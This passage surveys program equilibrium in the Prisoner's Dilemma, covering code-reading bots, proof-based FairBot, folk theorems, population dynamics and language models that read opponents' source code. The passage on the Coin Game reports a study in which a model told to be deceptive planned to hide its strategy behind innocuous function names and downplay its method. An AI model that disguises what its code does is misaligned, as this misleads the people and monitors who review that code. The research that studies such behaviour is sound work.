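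### Tournaments between people's programs

The first entrants in program tournaments relied mostly on the opponent's text. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld recalls an early contest, probably the one Alex Mennen ran on the forum LessWrong in 2013, in which several entries checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. As he remembers it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway. He was unsure even of the year, so his account is weak evidence about who won and why. But the method is clearly weak, because a program can include any word in a comment and do the opposite.

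Filan took part in a later tournament on Manifold, a prediction-market site. Players wrote short JavaScript programs, and any program that ran for too long was disqualified. Many entries cooperated if the opponent's code contained a string that, taken alone, meant "I will cooperate with you". Filan doubts that this makes sense on reflection, but he thinks simple text checks were better than nothing for players who couldn't fit a smarter analysis into a short program.

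The rules also let each player submit up to three programs and bet on which program would win. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to submit helpers that cooperated with one chosen program and defected against all others, and to bet on that program. A program's tournament score therefore depends on which other programs enter, and winning a tournament doesn't show that a program belongs to an equilibrium.

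### Language models as readers

A language model can read an opponent's code and predict what it will do without running it or proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this ability on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to say whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then made the code harder to read, first by removing the comments and class names, and then by replacing every name with a meaningless string.

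| Model | Original code | Without comments and class names | With all names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

The models evidently did more than recognise familiar names, but the best one was still wrong about one program in eight. Newer models may do better. Programs that used random numbers were harder to predict. The test also avoids the main difficulty of a program game, because the opponent always cooperates and reads no code. Running each program for ten rounds gives the answer, and the researchers used this method to produce the correct labels.

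In a second experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs that played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs were 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. After each match, each model saw the other's program and wrote a new one, for ten matches. The programs also received the opponent's current code. The researchers gave each model one of three goals: maximise its score, do so cooperatively, or do so with deception where useful. They ran each pairing of goals ten times.

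Models with any of the three goals generally scored highest against cooperative models. Deceptive and purely score-maximising models moderately exploited the cooperative ones. The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. They also became simpler and ended up as variants of tit for tat. This limits what the experiment can show about program equilibrium, since tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without access to source code.

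In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to write programs that cooperate with similar code, as a more tolerant version of CliqueBot. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 moves that followed mutual cooperation. But the instructions suggested cooperating in the first round and playing tit for tat if the code analysis was inconclusive, so two programs that never detected any similarity could have produced the same pattern.

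Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tried the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. One deceptive model planned a program that predicted the opponent's next move and chose the best reply. Its instructions were to hide the prediction behind harmless function names and describe the method as a slight improvement on a simple rule. Misleading names and comments might fool a language model that reads the code, but they don't affect a simulation, which only executes the program's instructions, or a proof about what those instructions do.

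Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had the model o4-mini rewrite one player's program after reading the other's. The model revised the program several times using error messages and scores from trial games, then did the same for the other player. In three games with three actions each, where both players always received the same payoff, the programs quickly reached the best joint outcome, with combined payoffs of 6 and 22 in two of the games. Results were unstable in a harder task, where two players had to collect food together on a grid.

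These games lack the conflict of the Prisoner's Dilemma because the players shared every payoff, so neither could gain by exploiting the other. The finished programs also didn't read their opponent's code, although the language model had read it while writing them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did no formal verification in their experiments, and in theirs, Lin and colleagues deliberately had a language model read the code instead of using proofs.

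### Comparing the methods

| Method | Running cost | Certainty | Tolerance of different code | Against an opponent that never halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying (CliqueBot) | One comparison of two texts | Complete | None | Defects immediately |
| Simulation (ε-grounded FairBot) | The opponent's running time; about 1/ε runs against a copy | Cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, and errs more often against random opponents | Any code that behaves the same | Usually never halts either |
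| Proof (bounded FairBot) | Too high for any computer if it tries every string; low if someone supplies a proof | Never cooperates with a defector if its formal system is sound | Any code with a short enough proof that it cooperates | Defects once the search ends |
| Reading by a language model | A few seconds to a minute per call in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments | At best 84% to 88% correct in their test | High, even with all names scrambled | Still gives an answer, but their test had no such opponents |

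If the rules count a program that never halts as a defector, ε-grounded FairBot fares the same against it as against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise it simulates the opponent forever and also counts as defecting. Under a time limit, FairBot has to stop the simulation early enough to return an action, so a slow cooperator can look the same as a program that never halts.

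Simulation is the easiest of the three tolerant methods to program. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* calls it the more intuitive approach and says that proving what an arbitrary program does is very challenging. Cooper and colleagues add that such a proof may be impossible to find if the opponent is a large neural network, but that anyone with the network's code and enough computing power can run it.

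A language model could also read the opponent's code and suggest a proof for bounded FairBot to check. Because FairBot would check the proof, a mistake by the model could not lead to exploitation.

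## Checking for equilibrium and seeing which outcomes it allows

### The test

To check whether a pair of programs is an equilibrium, we hold one program fixed and find the highest payoff that any program could get against it. Then we do the same for the other. The pair is an equilibrium if each program already gets the highest possible payoff against the other.

A player gets 3 only by defecting against a program that cooperates. An unexploitable program never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program gets more than 2 against it. If it also cooperates with its own copy, two copies get 2 each, and neither player can gain by switching programs. Barasz and colleagues prove both properties for FairBot and for PrudentBot, so two FairBots are an equilibrium, and so are two PrudentBots. A FairBot and a PrudentBot are also an equilibrium, because they cooperate with each other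 and neither can be exploited.

| Fixed program | Most that any program gets against it | A program that gets it |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | DefectBot |
| DefectBot | 1 | DefectBot |
| FairBot | 2 | FairBot |
| PrudentBot | 2 | FairBot |
| CupodBot | 3 | FairBot |

FairBot and CooperateBot get 2 each, but they are not an equilibrium, since FairBot's owner could get 3 by submitting DefectBot instead. Two CupodBots are also not an equilibrium, since they get 1 each and either owner could get 3 by switching to FairBot.

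Whether a pair of programs is an equilibrium can depend on which programs the rules allow. Two JustBots cooperate with each other, and no modal agent exploits JustBot, so the pair is an equilibrium if players may submit only modal agents. If the rules also allow programs that compare text, either player could get 3 by switching to one that exploits JustBot.

Two bounded FairBots are an equilibrium once their common search limit is large enough. Nobody knows whether the bounded PrudentBot that uses one formal system for both proofs cooperates with its copy. If it doesn't, two copies get 1 each and are not an equilibrium, because either player could get 2 by switching to a program that defects against DefectBot's exact text and cooperates with every other program. Bounded PrudentBot would cooperate with that program because it can easily prove both facts it needs.

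### Drifting away from FairBot

A player facing FairBot gets 2 by playing either FairBot or CooperateBot. The FairBot equilibrium is therefore *weak*, meaning that no switch raises a player's payoff but some leave it unchanged. The CliqueBot equilibrium is *strict*, since every switch lowers the player's payoff by at least 1.

This matters if programs meet at random in a large population and the successful ones become more common. In a population of FairBots, the share of CooperateBots can drift upwards. Suppose a fraction x are CooperateBots and the rest are FairBots. A new DefectBot gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 1 from each FairBot, for an average of 1 + 2x. The others get about 2, so DefectBots spread once x is above one half.

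The DefectBots' invasion need not last. Against a DefectBot, a FairBot gets 1 and a CooperateBot gets 0, so FairBots become more common relative to CooperateBots. DefectBots do better than FairBots only while CooperateBots outnumber FairBots, and after that the DefectBots' share falls. But if the FairBots have all died out by chance, the DefectBots take over permanently.

Two DefectBots are also a weak equilibrium, since a player who switches to FairBot still gets 1. FairBots that drift into a population of DefectBots get 1 from them and 2 from each other, so they spread. Two players who meet only once have no such process, and they face many equilibrium outcomes, including payoffs of 1 each and 2 each.

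### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

The *folk theorems* for repeated games show that the threat of later punishment can sustain a wide range of outcomes. As van der Hoek and colleagues point out, punishment seems impossible when a game is played only once, because each player must commit to an action but wants that commitment to depend on the other's. Programs make this dependence possible, and Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for games played by programs.

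His programs return a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a probability to each action, and players care about their average payoff. A player's *threat value* is the lowest average payoff that the others can hold the player to if they fix their mixed strategies first and the player then gives the best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because the opponent can defect and the best reply to defection pays 1. The theorem holds for any finite game:

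**A list of payoffs, one for each player, is the result of some program equilibrium if and only if the players can reach it with independent mixed strategies and no player gets less than their threat value.**

To prove the "if" part, take any outcome that meets both conditions and let every player submit this program:

```
AgreementBot(player_number, programs):
    for each other player i:
        if programs[i] != my_source:
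            return player_number's part in punishing player i
    return player_number's part in the agreed outcome
```

If everyone submits this program, the texts match and the players get the agreed payoffs. If player i submits any other text, all the others punish player i, who then gets at most the threat value. Player i's agreed payoff is at least that much, so switching gains nothing. CliqueBot is the special case in which the agreed outcome is mutual cooperation and the punishment is defection.

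For two players, the "only if" part follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, which implies that each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees at least the threat value whatever the opponent does. If a pair of programs gives a player less than that, the player can do better by switching to a program that always plays this strategy (DefectBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma), so the pair is not an equilibrium.

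### Unequal outcomes

The theorem allows outcomes that treat the players very differently. Suppose the agreement is that player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability 0.6:

- Player 1 gets 2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.2.
- Player 2 gets 2 with probability 0.6 and 3 otherwise, for an average of 2.4.

Player 1 may dislike these terms, but any other program faces certain defection and gets at most 1. Player 2 would like to defect every time, but a program that does so has a different text, so it also gets at most 1. Both players therefore keep to the agreement.

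More generally, let player 1 cooperate with probability a and player 2 with probability b. Each player gets 1 for defecting plus 2 if the other cooperates, so the averages are

- 1 − a + 2b for player 1,
- 1 − b + 2a for player 2.

Player 1 gets at least 1 when a is at most 2b, and player 2 does when b is at most 2a. An agreement is therefore an equilibrium exactly when neither player cooperates more than twice as often as the other. Half of all pairs of probabilities meet this condition. Player 2 can get at most 2.5 in equilibrium, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, which leaves player 1 with the threat value of 1.

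### Randomising together

Independent choices cannot produce every outcome that players might want. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (a 2007 working paper, published in 2010 as *A Commitment Folk Theorem*), give the example of two firms deciding whether to enter a market:

| | Firm 2 enters | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 enters** | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
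| **Firm 1 stays out** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each firm's threat value is 1. The firms could average 5 each by flipping one coin to decide which one enters. If they choose independently, they sometimes both enter or both stay out. The most they can then average on equal terms is about 2.8 each, when each enters with probability 5/9.

The firms don't need an outside party to flip the coin. In the construction by Kalai and colleagues, each player submits a plan for the joint outcome, along with a number between 0 and 1 and a fall-back action. A standard way to combine the two numbers is to add them and drop the whole-number part. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which gives 0.3. If the plan is for only firm 1 to enter when the result is below 0.5, then only firm 1 enters. If one firm picks its number uniformly at random, the result is uniformly random whatever number the other firm picks,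 so neither can bias the coin. If the plans don't match, both firms use their fall-back action, which here is to enter. This holds the other firm to a payoff of at most 1.

With this method, two players can reach every outcome of joint randomisation that gives each at least the threat value. Commitment is also voluntary, so a player can choose an ordinary action instead. The opponent's device can respond to this refusal, but not to which action the player chose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, a shared coin adds no new average payoffs, because each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from the two actions.

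Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2009) extends the folk theorem to general models of computation and allows joint randomisation, but it discounts the players' payoffs according to the computation time they use.

### Choosing among the equilibria

The folk theorems show that many agreements can hold, but they don't help players reach one. Suppose player 1 submits the version of AgreementBot for equal payoffs of 2, and player 2 submits the version for payoffs of 1.2 and 2.4. The texts differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. CliqueBot could fail because players might write the same agreement differently, and AgreementBot can also fail because they may want different agreements.

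Kalai and colleagues describe a divorce in which the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, hire a tough lawyer, who never cooperates, or manage without a lawyer. With only these choices, hiring the flexible lawyer is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the other spouse does. No program has this advantage in the full program game, because an opponent can submit a program that rewards or punishes any text.

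FairBot avoids the problem of different texts, and in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma it has only one outcome to look for, but other games have several. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining game, but do not show how to resolve it.

For example, suppose two players can each choose plan A, choose plan B, or refuse. They get 3 and 1 if both choose A, 1 and 3 if both choose B, and 0 each otherwise. Let ABot choose A if PA proves that its opponent chooses A, and refuse otherwise. Let BBot do the same for B.

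- Two ABots choose A by Löb's theorem, just as two FairBots cooperate, and they are an equilibrium.
- Two BBots choose B for the same reason, and they are an equilibrium too.
- ABot and BBot both refuse, because BBot never chooses A and ABot never chooses B.

Player 1 wants both to submit ABot, and player 2 wants both to submit BBot. If each submits the program they prefer, both get nothing. Löb's theorem makes either plan self-fulfilling once both programs look for it, but it gives no reason to prefer one plan over the other.

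A more accommodating program might look for a proof of A first and, if that search fails, for a proof of B. But BBot would need a proof that this program chooses B, which would have to show that the first search fails. PA cannot prove this, so BBot refuses, and the accommodating program then refuses too.

Barasz and colleagues expect the same difficulty if programs reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Programs could then agree on mixed strategies, and even the Prisoner's Dilemma would involve bargaining over outcomes such as 1.2 and 2.4.

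### Three or more players

AgreementBot works for any number of players, but it protects an agreement only against one deviator at a time. If two players deviate together, it punishes whichever comes first in its list, and the pair may gain at the others' expense.

In an example from Barasz and colleagues, three players lose a prize unless a majority agrees on how to split it. If the prize is 30 and the proposal is 10 each, two players could agree on 15 each instead. The excluded player could then offer one of them 16 to change sides. Whatever the split, some pair can do better together. Barasz and colleagues list bargaining among such coalitions as an open problem, and Kalai and colleagues restrict their theorem to two players.

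The "only if" part of Tennenholtz's theorem also needs more care with three players. Suppose each player names red or blue, and player 1 gets 1 unless all three name the same colour. If players 2 and 3 choose at random and independently, the lowest expected payoff they can hold player 1 to is 3/4. But if their programs can work out the probabilities that player 1's program will return each colour, they can both name the likelier one, and player 1 gets at most 1/2. According to van der Hoek and colleagues, Tennenholtz's programs can only compare texts. They could list a few of player 1's possible texts and respond to each, but player 1 can always submit a text that isn't on the list. In a language that let programs work out these probabilities, an equilibrium could give player 1 less than the threat value in the theorem.

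### Does defecting still pay once the programs are running?

Suppose both players have submitted FairBot, and one copy has just found a proof that the other cooperates. Defecting would now yield a payoff of 3, and cooperating only 2. The opponent's source code is already fixed, and nothing in the last step of this run can change what the opponent does, so the argument that defection dominates seems to apply again.

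But nobody makes a choice at that step. The players made their choices earlier, when they submitted their programs. A player who changes FairBot's `return Cooperate` to `return Defect` has submitted a different program. The opponent's FairBot reads that program, finds no proof that it cooperates, and defects, so the player gets 1 instead of 2. The submitted program is an ordinary cause of the opponent's action, because the opponent's program takes it as input. Someone who judges choices only by their causal effects, and who expects to face FairBot, therefore has no reason to submit a program that defects.

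Kalai and colleagues deal with a similar puzzle about how players can react to each other's choices if they choose simultaneously. In their model, each device responds to the opponent's *device*, never to the action the opponent finally takes.

The reply works only if the program that the opponent reads is the program that acts. If a player could secretly replace it afterwards, defection would again be the better action whatever the opponent did. The reply also assumes that somebody chose the program. Barasz and colleagues compare the exchange of source code to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills the boxes before the agent decides. If the agent is itself the program and nobody submitted it, philosophers disagree about whether to ask which act is best now or which program would have been best to be. The test for program equilibrium doesn't depend on settling this, because it considers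 only the players' choice of what to submit.

### Equilibria in a library of eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues computed all the equilibria of a small program game. They used payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, so mutual defection pays 0 and a player who cooperates with a defector loses 1. Players could submit CooperateBot, DefectBot, bounded FairBot, CupodBot or one of four programs that simulate their opponent:

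| Program | Cooperates if and only if the opponent |
|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or MirrorBot |

Players could also pick a program at random. This usually gives infinitely many equilibria, so Duclaux and colleagues listed the *extreme* ones, from which all the others follow by mixing. They found 21, in three groups:

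| Outcome | Extreme equilibria | What each player submits | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | Bounded FairBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 2 |
| Mutual cooperation with probability 11/18 | 1 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3), EBot (1/6) | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | DefectBot, or DefectBot (2/3) with OBot (1/3) | 0 |

The first group has 16 members because each player can use any of four strategies. Bounded FairBot is the only program that appears in all four, always with a probability of at least 1/9, and it keeps players from gaining by exploitation. When a player submits CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and bounded FairBot with probability 1/3, DefectBot gets 3 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise. That averages 2, the same as cooperating would get. If CooperateBot were any more likely, DefectBot would do better. TitForTatBot has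 a similar weakness, since OBot cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against TitForTatBot.

The equilibria with mixed strategies hold only because the library lacks certain other programs. For example, a program could defect against the exact texts of CooperateBot and TitForTatBot and cooperate with everyone else. It would get 3 against CooperateBot. Bounded FairBot can prove that the program will cooperate with it, so both would get 2. The program would therefore average more than 2 against a player who mixes bounded FairBot with CooperateBot alone. If the mixture includes TitForTatBot, an opponent could instead defect against TitForTatBot's text and cooperate with everyone else, including CooperateBot. TitForTatBot would then cooperate, and the opponent would again average more than 2. If these programs are allowed, the only one of the 16 fully cooperative equilibria that survives is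 the one in which both players always submit bounded FairBot.

### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of these programs with *replicator dynamics*, in which a program's share grows when its payoff is above the population's average and shrinks when it is below. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs. All of them reached full cooperation, although full defection is also an equilibrium.

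In 955 of them, bounded FairBot survived with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. It survived with only TitForTatBot in 30, with only CooperateBot in 7, and by itself in 8. Once only these three programs remain, each program scores 2 in every match and the shares stop changing. The model has no random drift after that point, though drift could raise the share of CooperateBots enough to give newly introduced defectors an advantage.

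To see how far the results depended on the library, Duclaux and colleagues tried three others:

| Library | Extreme equilibria | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven programs, without CupodBot | 21 | 100% |
| The original eight | 21 | 100% |
| Ten, with CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot added | 35 | 97.5% |
| Twelve, with CIMCIC and DIMDID also added | 69 | 100% |

DupocTrollBot defects against the exact text of bounded FairBot and cooperates with everyone else. DefectBot therefore gets 3 from it and bounded FairBot gets 0, which can make bounded FairBot very rare early on. In the ten-program library, 23 populations were still at full defection when the simulations ended. CIMCIC solves this problem because it treats the original eight programs just as bounded FairBot does, but DupocTrollBot doesn't recognise its text. (DIMDID is CIMCIC with the two actions exchanged.)

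Bounded FairBot's matches with DBot and EBot are undecided because of the bounded consistency problem. Under Duclaux and colleagues' usual assumption, it defects against both and gets 3 from each match. If the proofs it needs fit within its limit, both sides cooperate and it gets only 2. In that case, two more partly cooperative equilibria appear, and 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation, while the other 41 are still at full defection at the end.

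### Partly readable code

So far each program has read its opponent's complete text. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only a *belief*, a list of possible opponents with a probability for each. A *transparency map* determines which belief a program receives about each opponent. If the belief always gives the actual opponent probability 1, the game is the ordinary program game. If the belief is the same for every opponent, the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, because no program can respond to what the other player submitted.

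Between these extremes, what matters is whether a player can change what their program does without changing what the opponent sees. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program they might submit, every belief it might receive and every action, there is another program that looks identical to the opponent and takes that action on that belief. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game. ("Pure" means that players don't pick programs at random.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection:

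1. Suppose two programs form an equilibrium in which player 2's program takes some action.
2. Player 1 can switch to a program that looks the same and takes the best reply to that action.
3. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so its action stays the same.
4. The switch cannot raise player 1's payoff, since the pair is an equilibrium. Player 1's original action was therefore already a best reply.
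5. The same argument applies to player 2, so the two actions are a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

Every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when the players use programs that ignore their input, so mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of transparency. A deviation might be undetectable if, for example, the opponent knows only how a program behaves on certain test inputs. The program's owner can then change what it does on all other inputs.

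For their simulations, Duclaux and colleagues adapted the eight programs to act on beliefs about which opponent they face. Each adapted program works out what it would do against every possible opponent. It then adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, which they call its *caution*. If a program would cooperate with opponents whose combined probability is 0.7, it cooperates at caution 0.6 but defects at caution 0.8. The adapted bounded FairBot is exploitable, because the actual opponent may be one of the programs it would have defected against.

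Beliefs give higher probabilities to programs that resemble the actual opponent. One family of maps measures resemblance by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently, and the other by comparing the structure of their source code. Transparency is the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal drawn from the map removes on average. Eight equally likely programs give 3 bits of uncertainty, so a transparency of 0.48 means that the signal removes about 1.44 bits on average.

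Full cooperation becomes an equilibrium only above a certain transparency, which rises with caution:

| Caution | Minimum transparency, behavioural map | Minimum transparency, source-code map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change is abrupt. With the behavioural map and caution 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. Below the minimum, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of the behavioural map. In those ranges, populations cycle among CupodBot, bounded FairBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and about a fifth of matches end in mutual cooperation.

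At caution 1, a program cooperates only if it is certain. When transparency is less than full, every belief assigns some probability to DefectBot, so bounded FairBot never cooperates.

These minimums depend heavily on the threshold rule. Whenever transparency is above 0 in these maps, the belief gives the actual opponent the highest probability, because no other program resembles it as closely as it resembles itself. A program that responded only to the most probable opponent would therefore act as it does with full transparency. Two such programs based on bounded FairBot would cooperate even at transparency 0.01. The table shows how much information cautious programs of one design need before they cooperate, which may be far more than cooperation requires.

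The minimums also assume that the undecided proofs don't fit within the limit. If they fit, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but there is no single minimum. At the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, disappear, and return as transparency increases. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency generally allows more equilibrium outcomes. More transparency helps programs detect a deviation, but it also changes every program's input, which may break an agreement that held with less information.
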